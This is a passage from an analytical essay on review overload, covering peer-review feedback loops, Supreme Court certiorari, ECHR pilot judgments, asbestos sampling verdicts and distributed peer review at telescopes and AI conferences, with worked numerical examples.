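All of these studies measure errors among the items an institution happens to receive. Less accurate review may also change what people submit. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a prestigious journal with a fixed number of places. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are and, as in Fourie's model of fees, weigh their chance of acceptance against the cost of submitting. If publication is worth ten times the cost of trying, anyone who sees more than a 10% chance will submit. The feedback then works as follows:

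1. Submissions rise, perhaps because publication in a top journal has become more valuable for a career.
2. Editors give their best reviewers more work or turn to less suitable ones, and reviews become less accurate.
3. Chance plays a larger part in decisions, so weaker papers have better odds and strong papers have worse ones.
4. Authors who would have held back a weaker paper now submit it, which adds to the load on reviewers.

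To see how much the odds can change in the third step, suppose the quality of a journal's submissions follows a bell curve, and the journal publishes the fifth that reviewers score highest. If the standard deviation of the reviewers' errors is half that of quality, a paper of average quality has a 3% chance of acceptance. If the two are equal, its chance rises to 12%, while the chance for an excellent paper, two standard deviations above average, falls from 98% to 79%. An author who needs a 10% chance to make submission worthwhile would submit the average paper only in the second case.

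The loop can level off. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples, submissions settle at a higher level than they would have if review had stayed accurate. The loop also slows recovery from a temporary surge, because errors made during the surge encourage people to keep submitting for a while after it ends.

More journals of similar standing make the problem worse, because an unreliable rejection gives an author little reason to think the paper is weak and stop submitting it. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that journals share their reviews of rejected papers, stop sending most revised papers back to referees, and consider paying for reviews. Payment would let a journal recruit more good reviewers when submissions rise, which could break the loop at its second step.

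The loop remains a prediction. ICLR's growth is consistent with it, but papers becoming easier to write could also explain that growth, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings cannot test the loop. The loop also depends on people noticing that their odds have changed. Civil litigants apparently did not notice, since Huang found no abrupt change in the number of civil appeals when reversals fell. Researchers may notice sooner because they submit more often and talk to one another about acceptances. But authors who already greatly overestimate their chances have less reason to respond to a small improvement.

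Reviewers may also reduce checking more for some authors than for others. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking, depending on the author's record. Suppose a reader gains 1 from a correct result, loses 2 by relying on a wrong one, and loses 0.2 by checking. Readers then ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right more than 90% of the time, and check everyone in between. If readers must divide the same attention among more papers and the loss from checking rises to 0.5, they check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time.

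In that case, unknown authors would gain nothing from less careful review, while well-known ones could publish more errors. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same paper under different names. When the only name on the paper was a Nobel laureate's, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it. That share rose to 48% for a version without any names and to 65% for one that named only the laureate's junior co-author. Hiding authors' names should limit such favouritism, though reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper.

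### When errors are cheap or someone catches them

Spending less time on each item makes sense only if the additional errors do little harm or someone corrects them in time. In a simple field, halving the time spent examining a patent application saves about ten hours. Suppose this raises the grant rate by ten percentage points and all the extra patents are invalid. For every 100 applications, the office saves 1,000 hours and issues ten more bad patents. The saving is worthwhile only if the average bad patent costs society less than 100 hours of an examiner's time. Many patents are never used against anyone, but one lawsuit can cost far more than that.

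According to Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that giving examiners more time across the whole US system would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million on patent applications and lawsuits. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that they predicted doubling the time would lower the grant rate by 19 points, the top of the range in their original study. If the true effect is nearer ten points, the savings would presumably be smaller and might not cover the cost.

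A later check also needs someone with a reason to look for the error and a way to correct it. A company that faces a bad patent can challenge it after the patent office grants it. A researcher whose good paper ICLR rejects can submit it elsewhere. Someone who wrongly loses a federal appeal has far fewer options, because the Supreme Court takes few cases and mainly looks for circuits that openly disagree about the law. Huang points out that two circuits can state the same standard for reviewing trial judges' decisions but apply it with very different care, a difference the Supreme Court would rarely notice.

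## Deciding a few cases for the many

An institution can also fully review a few items and let the results guide how it handles the rest. The US Supreme Court does this when it decides one case to set a rule for all the others. The European Court of Human Rights has used single cases to make governments fix problems that affect thousands of people. A trial judge in Texas went further and tried to set damages for more than 2,000 people from a sample of verdicts.

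### How the Supreme Court came to choose its cases

In 1890 the Supreme Court was three years behind, according to *Did Congress Give the Court Power to Preselect Questions?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Congress required the Court to hear most appeals. An 1891 act created the courts of appeals. It still required the Supreme Court to hear some cases, including those about the meaning of the Constitution, but the new courts made the final decision in many others, such as patent cases and ordinary disputes between people from different states.

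Judges on those courts could still send the Supreme Court a question of law they were unsure about. In case the judges were careless or tried to keep an issue away from the justices, Congress also let the Supreme Court call up a case itself by issuing a writ of certiorari, an order to the lower court to send up the record. The Court rarely used the writ at first.

The relief lasted about 30 years. Hardiman (2026), in *The Judiciary Act of 1925*, reports that more than 500 cases were waiting by the early 1920s, and that the Court had to hear nearly three quarters of them. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had a group of justices draft a bill to make most of this work optional. Congress largely ignored it for almost three years, then passed it in early 1925. The Senate voted 76 to 1 for it, as MacWilliams notes in *Designing Men, Dangerous Innovation*. The number of pending cases fell by more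 than half within two years, and to 78 by 1937. In 1988 Congress removed nearly all the appeals the Court still had to hear.

*Debates on the Federal Judiciary* (Holt, 2013) reprints the justices' testimony for the bill. Justice Willis Van Devanter said that about a third of the Court's business benefited neither the litigants nor the public. The cases had already been through a trial and an appeal, and the Court upheld more than two thirds of the decisions it was obliged to review. Some people appealed only to cause delay, which Taft said favoured rich litigants over poor ones. But the Court had also been correcting errors in some of the decisions it reviewed, and under the new law many such errors would stand.

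### A petition today

Someone who loses in a court of appeals can ask the Supreme Court to take the case:

1. The loser files a petition setting out the questions the Court should answer. The other side can oppose it.
2. A law clerk, usually from the justices' shared pool, writes a memo about it.
3. The petition goes on a list for discussion if the memo recommends taking the case, if the chief justice thinks it significant, or if any other justice asks. Otherwise the Court denies it automatically.
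4. The justices discuss the listed petitions and take a case if at least four of the nine vote for it.
5. If fewer than four do, the lower court's decision stands, usually without explanation. The denial does not mean that the justices agree with that decision.
6. If the Court takes the case, both sides file full arguments, the justices decide by majority, and lower courts have to follow the rule they set.

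The vote of four is a custom that no statute requires. Four votes are enough to take a case but not to decide it, so a minority can make the other justices consider an issue they would rather avoid.

*Still Questioning Certiorari* (Hartnett, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court has said it denies about 97% of petitions without the justices discussing them together. That leaves about 180 of the year's 6,000 or so petitions to discuss. The Court takes 60 or 70, so a petition that is discussed has at least a one in three chance of being granted.

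### Rules for everyone, corrections for a few

Taft told Congress in 1922 that the Supreme Court would settle questions of law that mattered to the whole country, such as those on which two courts of appeals disagreed. The question of whether the lower court had decided a particular case correctly would be "one of minor consideration". Litigants would have to rely on the courts of appeals to correct ordinary mistakes.

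The courts of appeals now make the final decision in more than 99% of their cases. By Hardiman's count, the Supreme Court reversed or set aside 44 decisions in the term that began in October 2023. The courts of appeals decided 40,326 cases in 2023, so even if all 44 decisions had come from those courts, that would be about one in 900 of their cases.

In 1924, Benjamin Salinger, an Iowa judge, raised two objections to the bargain, and both still apply. First, when a lower court ignores a rule that everyone considers settled, it makes a serious error but raises no new question, so the Supreme Court has little reason to take the case. Second, unexplained denials would leave lawyers guessing about which cases the Court might hear.

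The justices gave Congress several assurances about how they would use their new freedom to choose cases. Hartnett concludes that they have kept only one, which was to hear a case if four of them voted to take it.

| Assurance in the 1920s | Practice today |
|---|---|
| Each justice considers each petition | Law clerks write the memos, mostly for several justices at once |
| The justices discuss and vote on every case | They discuss about 3% |
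| Four votes are enough to take a case | Four votes are still enough |
| No constitutional question of real merit will go unheard | The Court turns away some that its own members call serious |
| The Court will review the whole case | It reviews only the questions it selects |

In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the government must pay for private property it has no choice but to destroy, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor called a serious question. The Court also decides far fewer cases than Congress had reason to expect. The government's chief advocate at the Court predicted 400 to 500 a term under the 1925 act (Tyler 2010).

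The justices could hardly have kept all these promises as petitions multiplied. Discussing 6,000 petitions for five minutes each would take 500 hours a year. But the number of petitions does not explain why the Court reviews only parts of the cases it takes. Hartnett points out that this practice lets the Court uphold a decision that is wrong on a point it chose not to examine, or reverse a decision that was right for a reason the side that won below failed to raise when opposing the petition.

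Critics also object that the Court gained the power to set its own agenda. Choosing its cases weakens the Court's defence that it strikes down a law only because somebody's case requires it to. MacWilliams thinks agenda-setting belongs to legislatures. Tyler discusses a proposal by the law professors Paul Carrington and Roger Cramton to have a group of appeals judges choose the Supreme Court's cases. This would separate choosing the questions from answering them, but the appeals judges would then be choosing which of their own courts' decisions the justices could review.

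The legal scholar Tejas Narechania replies that the Court does sometimes explain, in its final opinion, why it took a case. In those explanations he found broad subjects that attract the justices, such as the interpretation of statutes and disagreements among lower courts. But he concedes that this does not show why the Court picks one case on a subject over another, and he wants the Court to give fuller reasons.

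A top court that chooses its cases can also create work for lower courts that it doesn't have to do itself. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), the Supreme Court broadly interpreted an 1871 law that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights. Federal courts received 280 suits under that law in 1960 and 3,586 in 1970, according to Hardiman. The growth of the civil rights movement probably accounts for part of the increase. Many of the suits may have been justified, but lower courts had to judge them, while the Supreme Court could decline almost all the resulting appeals.

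### One judgment for a whole country's fault

The European Court of Human Rights gets many applications that make the same complaint about the same country. Since 2004 it has dealt with some groups of these applications through pilot judgments. The Court decides a representative case in full and identifies the fault in national law or practice that caused the violation. It then tells the government to correct the fault and compensate everyone affected, and often puts the similar applications on hold in the meantime.

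If the government sets up a working remedy, the Court sends the waiting applicants to it and closes their cases. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, supervises what the government does.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (2017) counts 35 final pilot judgments until then, on problems such as slow courts and poor prison conditions. By the Court's own assessment, governments carried out most of them successfully. The first arose from a dispute over property that Polish families had lost when borders moved after the Second World War. Poland introduced a compensation scheme, and the Court closed the procedure.

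The method failed in Ukraine. Ukrainian courts had ordered the state to pay people pensions, wages and benefits, and the state had not paid. In October 2009, with about 1,400 similar applications pending, the Strasbourg court issued a pilot judgment in the case of Yuriy Ivanov. It gave Ukraine a year to create a remedy and later extended the deadline by six months. Ukraine missed it, so in February 2012 the court decided to resume the waiting cases, which it then handled in large groups with standard awards. Ukraine passed a law in June 2012 to pay the debts but did not provide enough money.

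In October 2017 the Court stopped deciding these cases. Its Grand Chamber voted ten to seven to strike out 12,143 applications and pass them to the Committee of Ministers. What applicants with this complaint were due depended heavily on when the Court reached their case.

| Stage | What the applicant was due |
|---|---|
| Ivanov's own case, 2009 | The unpaid debt, €174 for inflation and €2,500 in damages |
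| First group judgment, July 2012 | €1,500 for delays of up to three years, €3,000 for longer ones |
| Judgments from June 2013 | €2,000, with the debt still owed |
| Government offers the Court accepted from 2015 | €1,000 and a promise to pay the debt |
| Burmych, October 2017 | No award from the Court, with the debt still owed |

Even people who were awarded money did not always get it. Some wrote to the Court to say that the government had ignored the judgment or broken its promise.

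The majority argued that individual awards were not solving the problem. The Court had disposed of 14,430 of these applications since July 2012, but more than 200 new ones were arriving each month, and about 120,000 people in Ukraine held unpaid judgments. The Court was in effect becoming part of Ukraine's debt-collection system while 27,000 non-repetitive cases that deserved examination waited. The majority said the 12,143 applicants were still entitled to redress from Ukraine and that the Court could reopen their cases, but this left them relying on the government that had already failed to pay.

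The seven dissenting judges objected that nobody had examined the facts of most of the 12,143 cases, which might differ from one another. The Court's figures support this objection. It had found 8,563 of the 14,430 applications it had disposed of, or 59%, inadmissible. About 5,600 applications failed after a single ruling in 2014 that Ukraine could lawfully reduce certain benefits. The cases still pending in 2017 may have been stronger, since the Court had already removed many weak ones. But the earlier results show that applications with the same label could have very different merits. The lead applicants in *Burmych* included a woman who lived and worked in an area of radioactive contamination and a company from Donetsk.

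Kindt (2017), writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers, criticized the Court for leaving thousands of victims unable to bring their cases before it. The decision removed 12,143 cases from the Court's queue, but no debts were paid as a result. At €2,000 each, the awards the Court declined to make would have totaled about €24 million. The decision may still have been the better use of the judges' time, because more awards would probably have attracted more applications.

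### From a sample of verdicts to everyone's damages

When thousands of people sue over the same product or accident, a judge can begin with bellwether trials, which are full trials of a few claims chosen to represent the others. The verdicts give both sides an idea of what the remaining claims are worth, which helps them settle. A claimant who dislikes the offer can normally still go to trial.

Robert Parker, a federal trial judge in Texas, tried to use the sample to decide the other claims as well. His court had more than 3,000 claims from people who said that asbestos insulation had made them or a relative ill. By the time he ruled in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (Parker, 1990), 448 members of the group had died waiting and several manufacturers were bankrupt. A court-appointed expert had concluded that trying the claims one at a time was "not an option".

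The Fifth Circuit's *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* describes how two juries set damages in 160 sample cases covering five diseases. After a one-day hearing, Judge Parker found that the samples fairly represented the 2,128 remaining claims. He planned to assign each remaining claim to one of the five diseases and award the average from the sample cases for that disease. Trying all 2,288 claims separately, at one a week, would have taken 44 years.

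A fairly small sample can estimate an average well. Suppose 2,000 people have the same disease, and full trials would award $250,000 to 80% of them and $1.5 million to the other 20%, who are much sicker. The true average is $500,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far awards typically lie from the average, is also $500,000. If the court tries 100 claims chosen at random,

standard error of the average = standard deviation / √(sample size) = $500,000 / √100 = $50,000.

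In about 95% of such samples, the average will be within two standard errors of the true average, or between $400,000 and $600,000. The defendants would then pay between $800 million and $1.2 billion in total, when they should pay $1 billion. Trying 400 claims instead of 100 would halve the error.

But a perfect estimate would still be unfair to the claimants. If the court gives everyone $500,000, the defendants pay the right total, but 1,600 people get $250,000 too much and the 400 sickest get $1 million too little. A larger sample would not correct this. Only sorting people into groups with more similar claims would help, and each group would then need its own sample. Parker's 160 cases averaged 32 per disease. With the same spread of awards, the standard error for 32 cases would be about $88,000.

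Individual trials have errors too, because different juries may value the same injury differently. Suppose that all 2,000 claims are really worth $500,000 and the whole spread of verdicts comes from the juries. A claimant who goes to trial will then typically be $500,000 away from the right amount, while one who accepts the sample average will be only about $50,000 away. With a sample of 100, the average is more accurate overall whenever

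variance among the true values of claims < about 0.98 × variance among juries judging the same claim.

An ordinary set of verdicts shows only the sum of these two variances. To separate them, a court would have to put some claims before more than one jury, just as the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same papers.

In 1998 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected Parker's plan, holding that Texas law and the constitutional right to a jury trial required individual decisions. The ruling protected the sickest claimants from getting an average award, and defendants from paying people who might have lost at trial. But it did not shorten the wait, as the plan was meant to do. The University of Texas School of Law's *Complex Litigation* (1998) warned that the ruling might also stop other attempts to speed up mass claims through sampling.

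Parker had joined the Fifth Circuit by then. In another mass claim, *In Re: Chevron USA* (Parker, 1997), the court allowed a trial of 30 selected plaintiffs to go ahead but did not let the trial judge apply the results to the other claims. How a court selects the cases matters as much as how many it tries. If each side picks its 15 strongest, the verdicts may show the range of possible outcomes, but their average is a poor guide to a typical claim.

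Paying everyone the average can also change who claims. If each claimant gets $500,000, people with very minor injuries have a strong reason to join, and the sickest have reason to leave and sue separately if they can. An average that was correct for the original group would then be too high for the new one.

### Conditions for deciding by example

A few decisions can settle many others only if the cases are alike in whatever determines the result. Two applications about the same unpaid pension may qualify, but two patent applications rarely do, because each invention must be compared separately with earlier work. The institution should check that the cases are alike, for example by fully reviewing a random sample, instead of assuming so because they share a label.

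Deciding a few cases for the many also works only if lower bodies apply the rulings and have the money, time and incentive to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court can leave most errors alone because 12 regional courts of appeals follow its rulings and handle tens of thousands of cases a year. The Strasbourg court had no comparable body in Ukraine to apply its rulings.

People who apply a rule also need a way to ask what to do when it does not seem to fit. Courts of appeals can still formally send questions to the Supreme Court, but in 2024 one declined to try, noting that the justices had not accepted any for 43 years. Hartnett describes other ways appeals judges try to get the Court's attention. Some write dissents that read like petitions, and a majority can push the law so far in one direction that the justices find it hard to let the decision stand.

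## Making submitters review each other

Quotas, quick rejections and sample verdicts reduce the work that submissions create, but they don't add reviewers. Reciprocal review requires people who submit work to review the work of others, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of submissions. Fee income grows too, but training new experts takes time even when there is money for it, whereas someone who has just written a proposal can often judge another one straight away.

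The load on each person is

reviews per reviewer = reviews needed per submission / reviewers who come with each submission.

When submitters review each other, more submissions don't by themselves increase each reviewer's load. If every paper needs three reviews and brings one reviewer, each reviewer writes three, whether 1,000 papers arrive or 50,000. The load rises if papers start to bring fewer reviewers.

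### A design for telescopes

In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for time on the telescopes of the European Southern Observatory. At 20 minutes each, that meant a full working week, followed by several days of meetings. The observatory's applications had doubled in a decade. With Donald Saari, an expert on the mathematics of voting, he designed a way to hand the work to the applicants, now known as distributed review. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed these steps:

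1. Each applicant receives several rival proposals from the same subfield, and exchanges any that involve a conflict of interest.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order the whole community would choose, setting aside personal preference.
3. Anyone who misses the deadline forfeits their own proposal.
4. The observatory combines the short rankings into one long list.
5. Applicants whose rankings come close to the combined list move a few places up it.

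The combined list comes from a Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. If each applicant ranks seven proposals, the best gets six points, the second-best gets five, and the last gets none. A proposal with seven reviewers can get at most 42 points.

Merrifield and Saari tested the design on 100 simulated proposals of known merit, with reviewers who could not distinguish proposals within ten places of each other. When each reviewer ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined list were about as large as that uncertainty. They then made 10% of the reviewers rank at random and 5% reverse their rankings on purpose. The combined list became less accurate, but the saboteurs disagreed so strongly with everyone else that the observatory could have identified them and dropped their votes.

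The design also discourages people from submitting many weak proposals. Merrifield and Saari worried that applicants who saw review becoming more random would "buy more lottery tickets", much as Bergstrom and Gross later predicted for journals. Under distributed review, applicants must read another set of proposals for each extra one they submit.

### The National Science Foundation's trial

The NSF tried the design in 2013 on proposals for research on sensors. It sorted them into groups of 25 to 40, and applicants had 30 days to rank seven proposals and write a review of each. NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals* explains how it calculated the bonus for good reviewing. Suppose the combined list puts seven proposals in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, and a reviewer ranked them D, A, E, G, F, B, C. The reviewer placed A one position too low, B four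 too low, and so on, for a total error of 18. An exact reversal would give 24, the maximum. The reviewer's own proposal then moves up by about

2 × (24 − 18) / 24 = half a place.

A perfect match would earn two places and an exact reversal none.

NSF (2016) reports that applicants submitted 131 projects, more than at any of the previous 14 deadlines. Their reviews averaged 375 words, compared with about 265 before. Officials from related programmes read 35 of the reviews and rated them about as good as those they usually received, or somewhat worse. Reviewers of the same proposal disagreed more than in earlier years, perhaps because they never met to discuss it.

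The trial saved the agency the cost of panel meetings and much of the programme officer's time, but it required more reviewing, with seven reviews per proposal instead of the usual three or four. No panel judged the same proposals, so the trial could not show whether distributed review would pick the same winners as a panel.

The Gemini Observatory made that comparison on a small scale in 2014, when it asked Canadian applicants to rank one another's proposals after its regular committee had received them. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that the applicants' ranking correlated somewhat with the committee's grades, and that the two agreed on the weakest proposals. But the applicants whose proposals the committee rated highest did not take part. People who declined cited, among other reasons, a thesis to finish, the burden of reading ten proposals, and confidence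 that they would get telescope time anyway. If reviewing is voluntary, an institution may lose some of its best-qualified reviewers.

### Five years at ALMA

The largest test comes from ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile that receives about seven times as many requests as it can grant. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, three times as many people as in 2011. It switched most proposals to distributed review in 2021, and since 2022 it has used this method for all but the largest programmes, which make up about 2% of proposals. Each team names one member to rank and comment on ten other proposals, and ALMA rejects the team's proposal if that person does not submit the reviews.

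*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five rounds of distributed review, covering 8,086 proposals, with eight rounds of panels. In 2019, the last year of panels, each panellist wrote 68 reviews on average. In 2025, 1,106 people wrote an average of about 14 each, more than the ten in one set, because people who lead several proposals may have several sets to review. Total reviewing rose because each proposal now has ten reviewers, up from six to eight in the last few years of panels.

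The overall pattern of rankings changed little. Proposals from Europe and North America still did better than average, first-time applicants still did worse, and the top 15% of proposals covered as many scientific topics as before. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but their rankings had started to fall in 2019, when ALMA began hiding who led each proposal. ALMA adopted full dual anonymity, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's names, at the same time as distributed review, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

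Similar overall patterns do not prove that the same proposals would have won under both systems, because a panel and a crowd of applicants could favour the same regions and topics but choose different projects within them. Comparing how individual reviewers judge the same proposals is more informative. When two applicants ranked the same pair of proposals, they put them in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Panellists agreed just as rarely before their meetings, but 63–71% of the time after discussion.

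Ten judgments together contain useful information even when agreement is only 56–57%. If reviewers' judgments follow a bell curve, that level of agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers. The formula used earlier for ICLR then gives a correlation of about 0.72 between the average scores from two separate sets of ten reviewers, compared with 0.42 for three reviews of an ICLR paper in 2027. This assumes that reviewers make their errors independently.

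Discussion makes panel members agree more, but it may improve their judgments less than that agreement suggests. Carpenter and Corvillón cite experiments in which separate panels judged the same proposals. Members came to agree within each panel, yet the panels reached substantially different results. Discussion can still catch a factual mistake that only one reader in ten would notice, whereas averaging the readers' rankings can easily hide that reader's objection.

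The written comments are harder to control than the rankings. In 2025, 228 reviewers rated other reviewers' comments without seeing who wrote them or how those reviewers had ranked the proposals. They rated 54% of the comments high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. Since each proposal gets ten reviews, about 65% of applicants can expect at least one low-quality review (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Panel chairs used to discourage careless work, but now ALMA's staff have to monitor 16,000 reviews a year.

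Raters rated students' comments as highly as those of senior astronomers, and comments from reviewers who knew little about a topic about as highly as those from specialists. This may mean that students review competently, or that raters cannot tell an informed comment from a fluent one. The rankings favour the first explanation, since students agreed with senior researchers almost as often as senior researchers agreed with each other.

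### Who counts as a reviewer at AI conferences

ALMA lets graduate students review, so every proposal can supply a reviewer. The large AI conferences are more selective. Arbuzov and colleagues note that ICLR and ACL, the computational linguistics association, accept only authors with a qualifying record as reciprocal reviewers. One such author can cover several papers. ICLR's chairs explain that early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge whether a finding is new. But a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts.

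The roughly 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions without a qualified author therefore needed reviews but supplied no reviewers. If 100 papers need 300 reviews and 20 of them supply no reviewer, the other 80 have to supply an average of 3.75 reviews each instead of three. As the account of ICLR's entry limits showed, the papers without a qualified author also did worse, both in desk screening and in full review. That gives the chairs some reason to doubt that their authors would review well, although someone who writes a weak paper can still recognize a good one. The chairs also say that many of these papers were excellent.

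In software engineering, reciprocal review is mostly voluntary. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) describes a common ideal of reviewing as much as one is reviewed, which means about three reviews for each paper submitted. No one can enforce this, because conferences and journals keep separate records. At ASE, one of the field's main conferences, the programme committee grew from 148 members to 326 between 2020 and 2025, but submissions grew from 408 to 1,136, so the average load rose from about eight papers per member to more than ten. Parra and colleagues want conferences to require authors to review, after they take an online course in reviewing.

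When submissions to ACL Rolling Review surged in May 2026, it already required submitters to review each other's papers. It had 6,569 more papers than in January but only 2,003 more reviewers. At three reviews per paper, each additional reviewer would have had to write almost ten reviews to cover the increase.

ACL Rolling Review lowered the bar for reviewers and required more reviewing from authors with several papers, after considering an equal load for all qualified authors. Its editors conceded that the quality of reviews might suffer. Requiring more from prolific authors follows the logic of Merrifield and Saari's design, but here the authors learned their load only after they had submitted. The editors needed several days after the deadline to work out who was qualified. Many authors had asked for a light load on a form that turned out to cover only voluntary reviewing. The editors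 refused to reduce anyone's share because they had no volunteers to take over, but they let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

ALMA's experience suggests that lowering the bar for reviewers may do less harm than the editors feared. But astronomers there rank short proposals, which is a different job from checking whether an experiment supports a paper's conclusions. People forced to review may also put in less effort, and some may hand the work to an AI.

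### The temptation to rank rivals low

Submitters compete with the people whose work they judge. Suppose 25 applicants compete for four grants, and one suspects her proposal is fifth best. If she ranks the strongest proposals in her pile last, one of those may drop below hers.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, studied the NSF rules and found that the bonus can deter this kind of cheating. An applicant who reverses her ranking disagrees with nearly everyone else and gives up a bonus of as much as two places. But the bonus did not deter two applicants who agreed to promote each other's proposals, and even one such pair could do significant harm. An applicant might also hurt a rival through other forms of dishonest ranking and still keep part of the bonus.

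The bonus also rewards reviewers for guessing what others will say. A reviewer who alone sees the promise of an unusual proposal does better to rank it where she expects the others to put it. Unusual proposals are at a disadvantage even when everyone ranks honestly. Suppose four of seven reviewers rank a proposal first and three rank it last. It gets 24 points out of 42, while a proposal that all seven rank third gets 28. Merrifield and Saari suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative work, so that the consensus would shift toward it. ALMA's steady range of topics is weak evidence that daring projects still get through, because a daring project and a cautious one can have the same keyword.

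Partitioning applicants into groups removes the temptation to rank rivals low, and it doesn't reward conformity. Suppose six applicants compete for two grants. The agency randomly puts Ana, Ben and Carla in one group and David, Eva and Finn in the other, and sets aside one grant for each group. Each group ranks only the other group's proposals. Ana can influence whether David, Eva or Finn wins, but she can't affect her own chances. The agency has to fix the number of grants per group in advance, because if it merged the two lists by score, Ana could again gain by marking down a strong proposal from the other group.

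The fixed split makes the selection somewhat less accurate. With six applicants, there is a 40% chance that the two best proposals land in the same group, and then one of them loses. The loss shrinks as the groups grow. If 100 applicants compete for 20 grants, ten for each group of 50, between one and two of the best 20 proposals go unfunded on average, even if everyone ranks perfectly. NSF ruled out any such division in its trial because it wanted a single ranking of each group. The split also doesn't stop Ana and David from agreeing to rank each other first. Random assignment makes such deals harder to carry out, since neither knows in advance whose proposal they will get.

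A large pool reduces the temptation to mark down rivals, even without partitioning. An ALMA reviewer who moves a rival from first place to last lowers that proposal's average rank by only 0.9 of a place, because nine other people also ranked it. With about 1,600 proposals, this helps the reviewer only if the rival drops below the cutoff and the reviewer's own proposal is next in line.

### Sorting summaries first

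In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues proposed that submitters do a quick first ranking and that only the leading papers get full reviews. Every submission would name one author as a reader, who would not need seniority or past publications. An AI would draft a short summary of each paper under four headings (the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence), and the authors would correct it. Readers would sort the summaries in sets of ten, and each summary would go to 20 different readers.

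The table shows the plan for 1,000 submissions.

| Stage | Papers entering | Papers remaining | Work for readers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check for basic faults (optional) | 1,000 | 800 | None | 0 |
| Sorting summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sorts of ten, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full review | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |

This comes to 3.4 hours per submission, compared with six hours for three full reviews of every paper. For the 30,709 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, the total would fall from about 184,000 hours to 104,000. Including the half hour authors would spend correcting each summary would bring the time per submission close to four hours. The saving also depends on quick sorting, and would disappear if readers needed about 2.6 hours for ten summaries instead of one hour.

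In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, the staged design also selects papers more accurately. A paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% under the usual system. Most of the gain comes from collecting more opinions. The simulation gives each sort the same random error as a full review, so 20 sorts are far more reliable than three reviews.

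No one has measured how well people judge papers from such summaries. If the sorts were three times as noisy as a full review, the same paper's chance of acceptance would still be 85.8%. It would fall to today's level if readers were six times as noisy in both sorts and full reviews. Errors that readers share are more worrying, because adding readers does not cancel them out. When Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that everyone who read a paper shared part of the error, the chance dropped to 81.5%. All 20 readers might rank an important result low if it is hard to explain in four short paragraphs. The final full review would not correct this, because it only covers papers that have already ranked well.

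The simulation also leaves out cheating. Readers' own papers compete with the ones they sort, which gives them an incentive to rank unfairly. Partitioning would remove that incentive but make the selection somewhat worse. To limit cheating, Arbuzov and colleagues rely on random sets, 20 readers per paper and a record of how far each reader departs from the consensus. None of these defences has been tested on real authors. Authors whose papers stop before full review, 70% of the total, would also lose written reviews and get only a rough rank or an automated report.

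### Competent, accountable and numerous

Submitters can review each other only if producing an item requires much the same knowledge as judging one. Astronomers who write telescope proposals usually have that knowledge. Authors who cannot check their own paper's main claims are less likely to have it, and ICLR's chairs say that AI tools now let such people submit. A court could hardly ask plaintiffs to decide one another's cases, because a plaintiff can know what happened without knowing the law.

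The institution also needs a penalty that matters to the submitter. ALMA applicants spend weeks preparing a telescope proposal, so nearly all of them have good reason to deliver their reviews rather than forfeit the proposal. Someone with many quickly written submissions may prefer to lose one rather than spend a day reviewing. The threat of forfeiture also only ensures that a review arrives, and ALMA's staff have found that somebody still has to check whether the reviewer read the proposal.

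Finally, there must be enough submitters in the same field. NSF had each applicant review only a small fraction of their group, partly so that people could not easily guess who had reviewed them. In a subfield with ten applicants who all know one another, each would review most of the others, and conflicts of interest would rule out some of the pairings. The number of reviewers also grows as fast as submissions only if the new submissions come from additional people. If the same people send in twice as many papers, each has twice as many reviews to write.

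## Postponing review and checking afterwards

With the methods described so far, an institution tries to decide each item soon after it arrives. It can instead wait to see which items matter and review only those. It can leave an item undecided until someone asks for a decision, or let it through and examine it only if someone later uses or challenges it (after-the-fact review).

If an office receives 1,000 applications and carefully reviews each one on arrival, at 40 hours apiece, the work takes 40,000 hours. Suppose only 5% ever matter, and the office waits to review those. Even if each later review takes 200 hours because two sides argue over it, the total is only 10,000 hours. The saving disappears once 20% of the applications matter. This calculation leaves out any harm that unsound applications do in the meantime, which caused trouble in the early United States.

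### Patents without examination

From 1790, the US secretary of state, secretary of war and attorney general decided on patent applications, and any two of them could grant a patent. Thomas Jefferson, the first secretary of state, did much of the work himself, but all three men had other government duties. They granted only 57 patents in about three years, and inventors complained of delays and refusals.

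In 1793 Congress dropped the examination of patent applications. Anyone who filed the right papers and paid $30 received a patent, and the courts decided whether it was valid if a dispute arose. By 1836 the government had issued nearly 10,000 patents.

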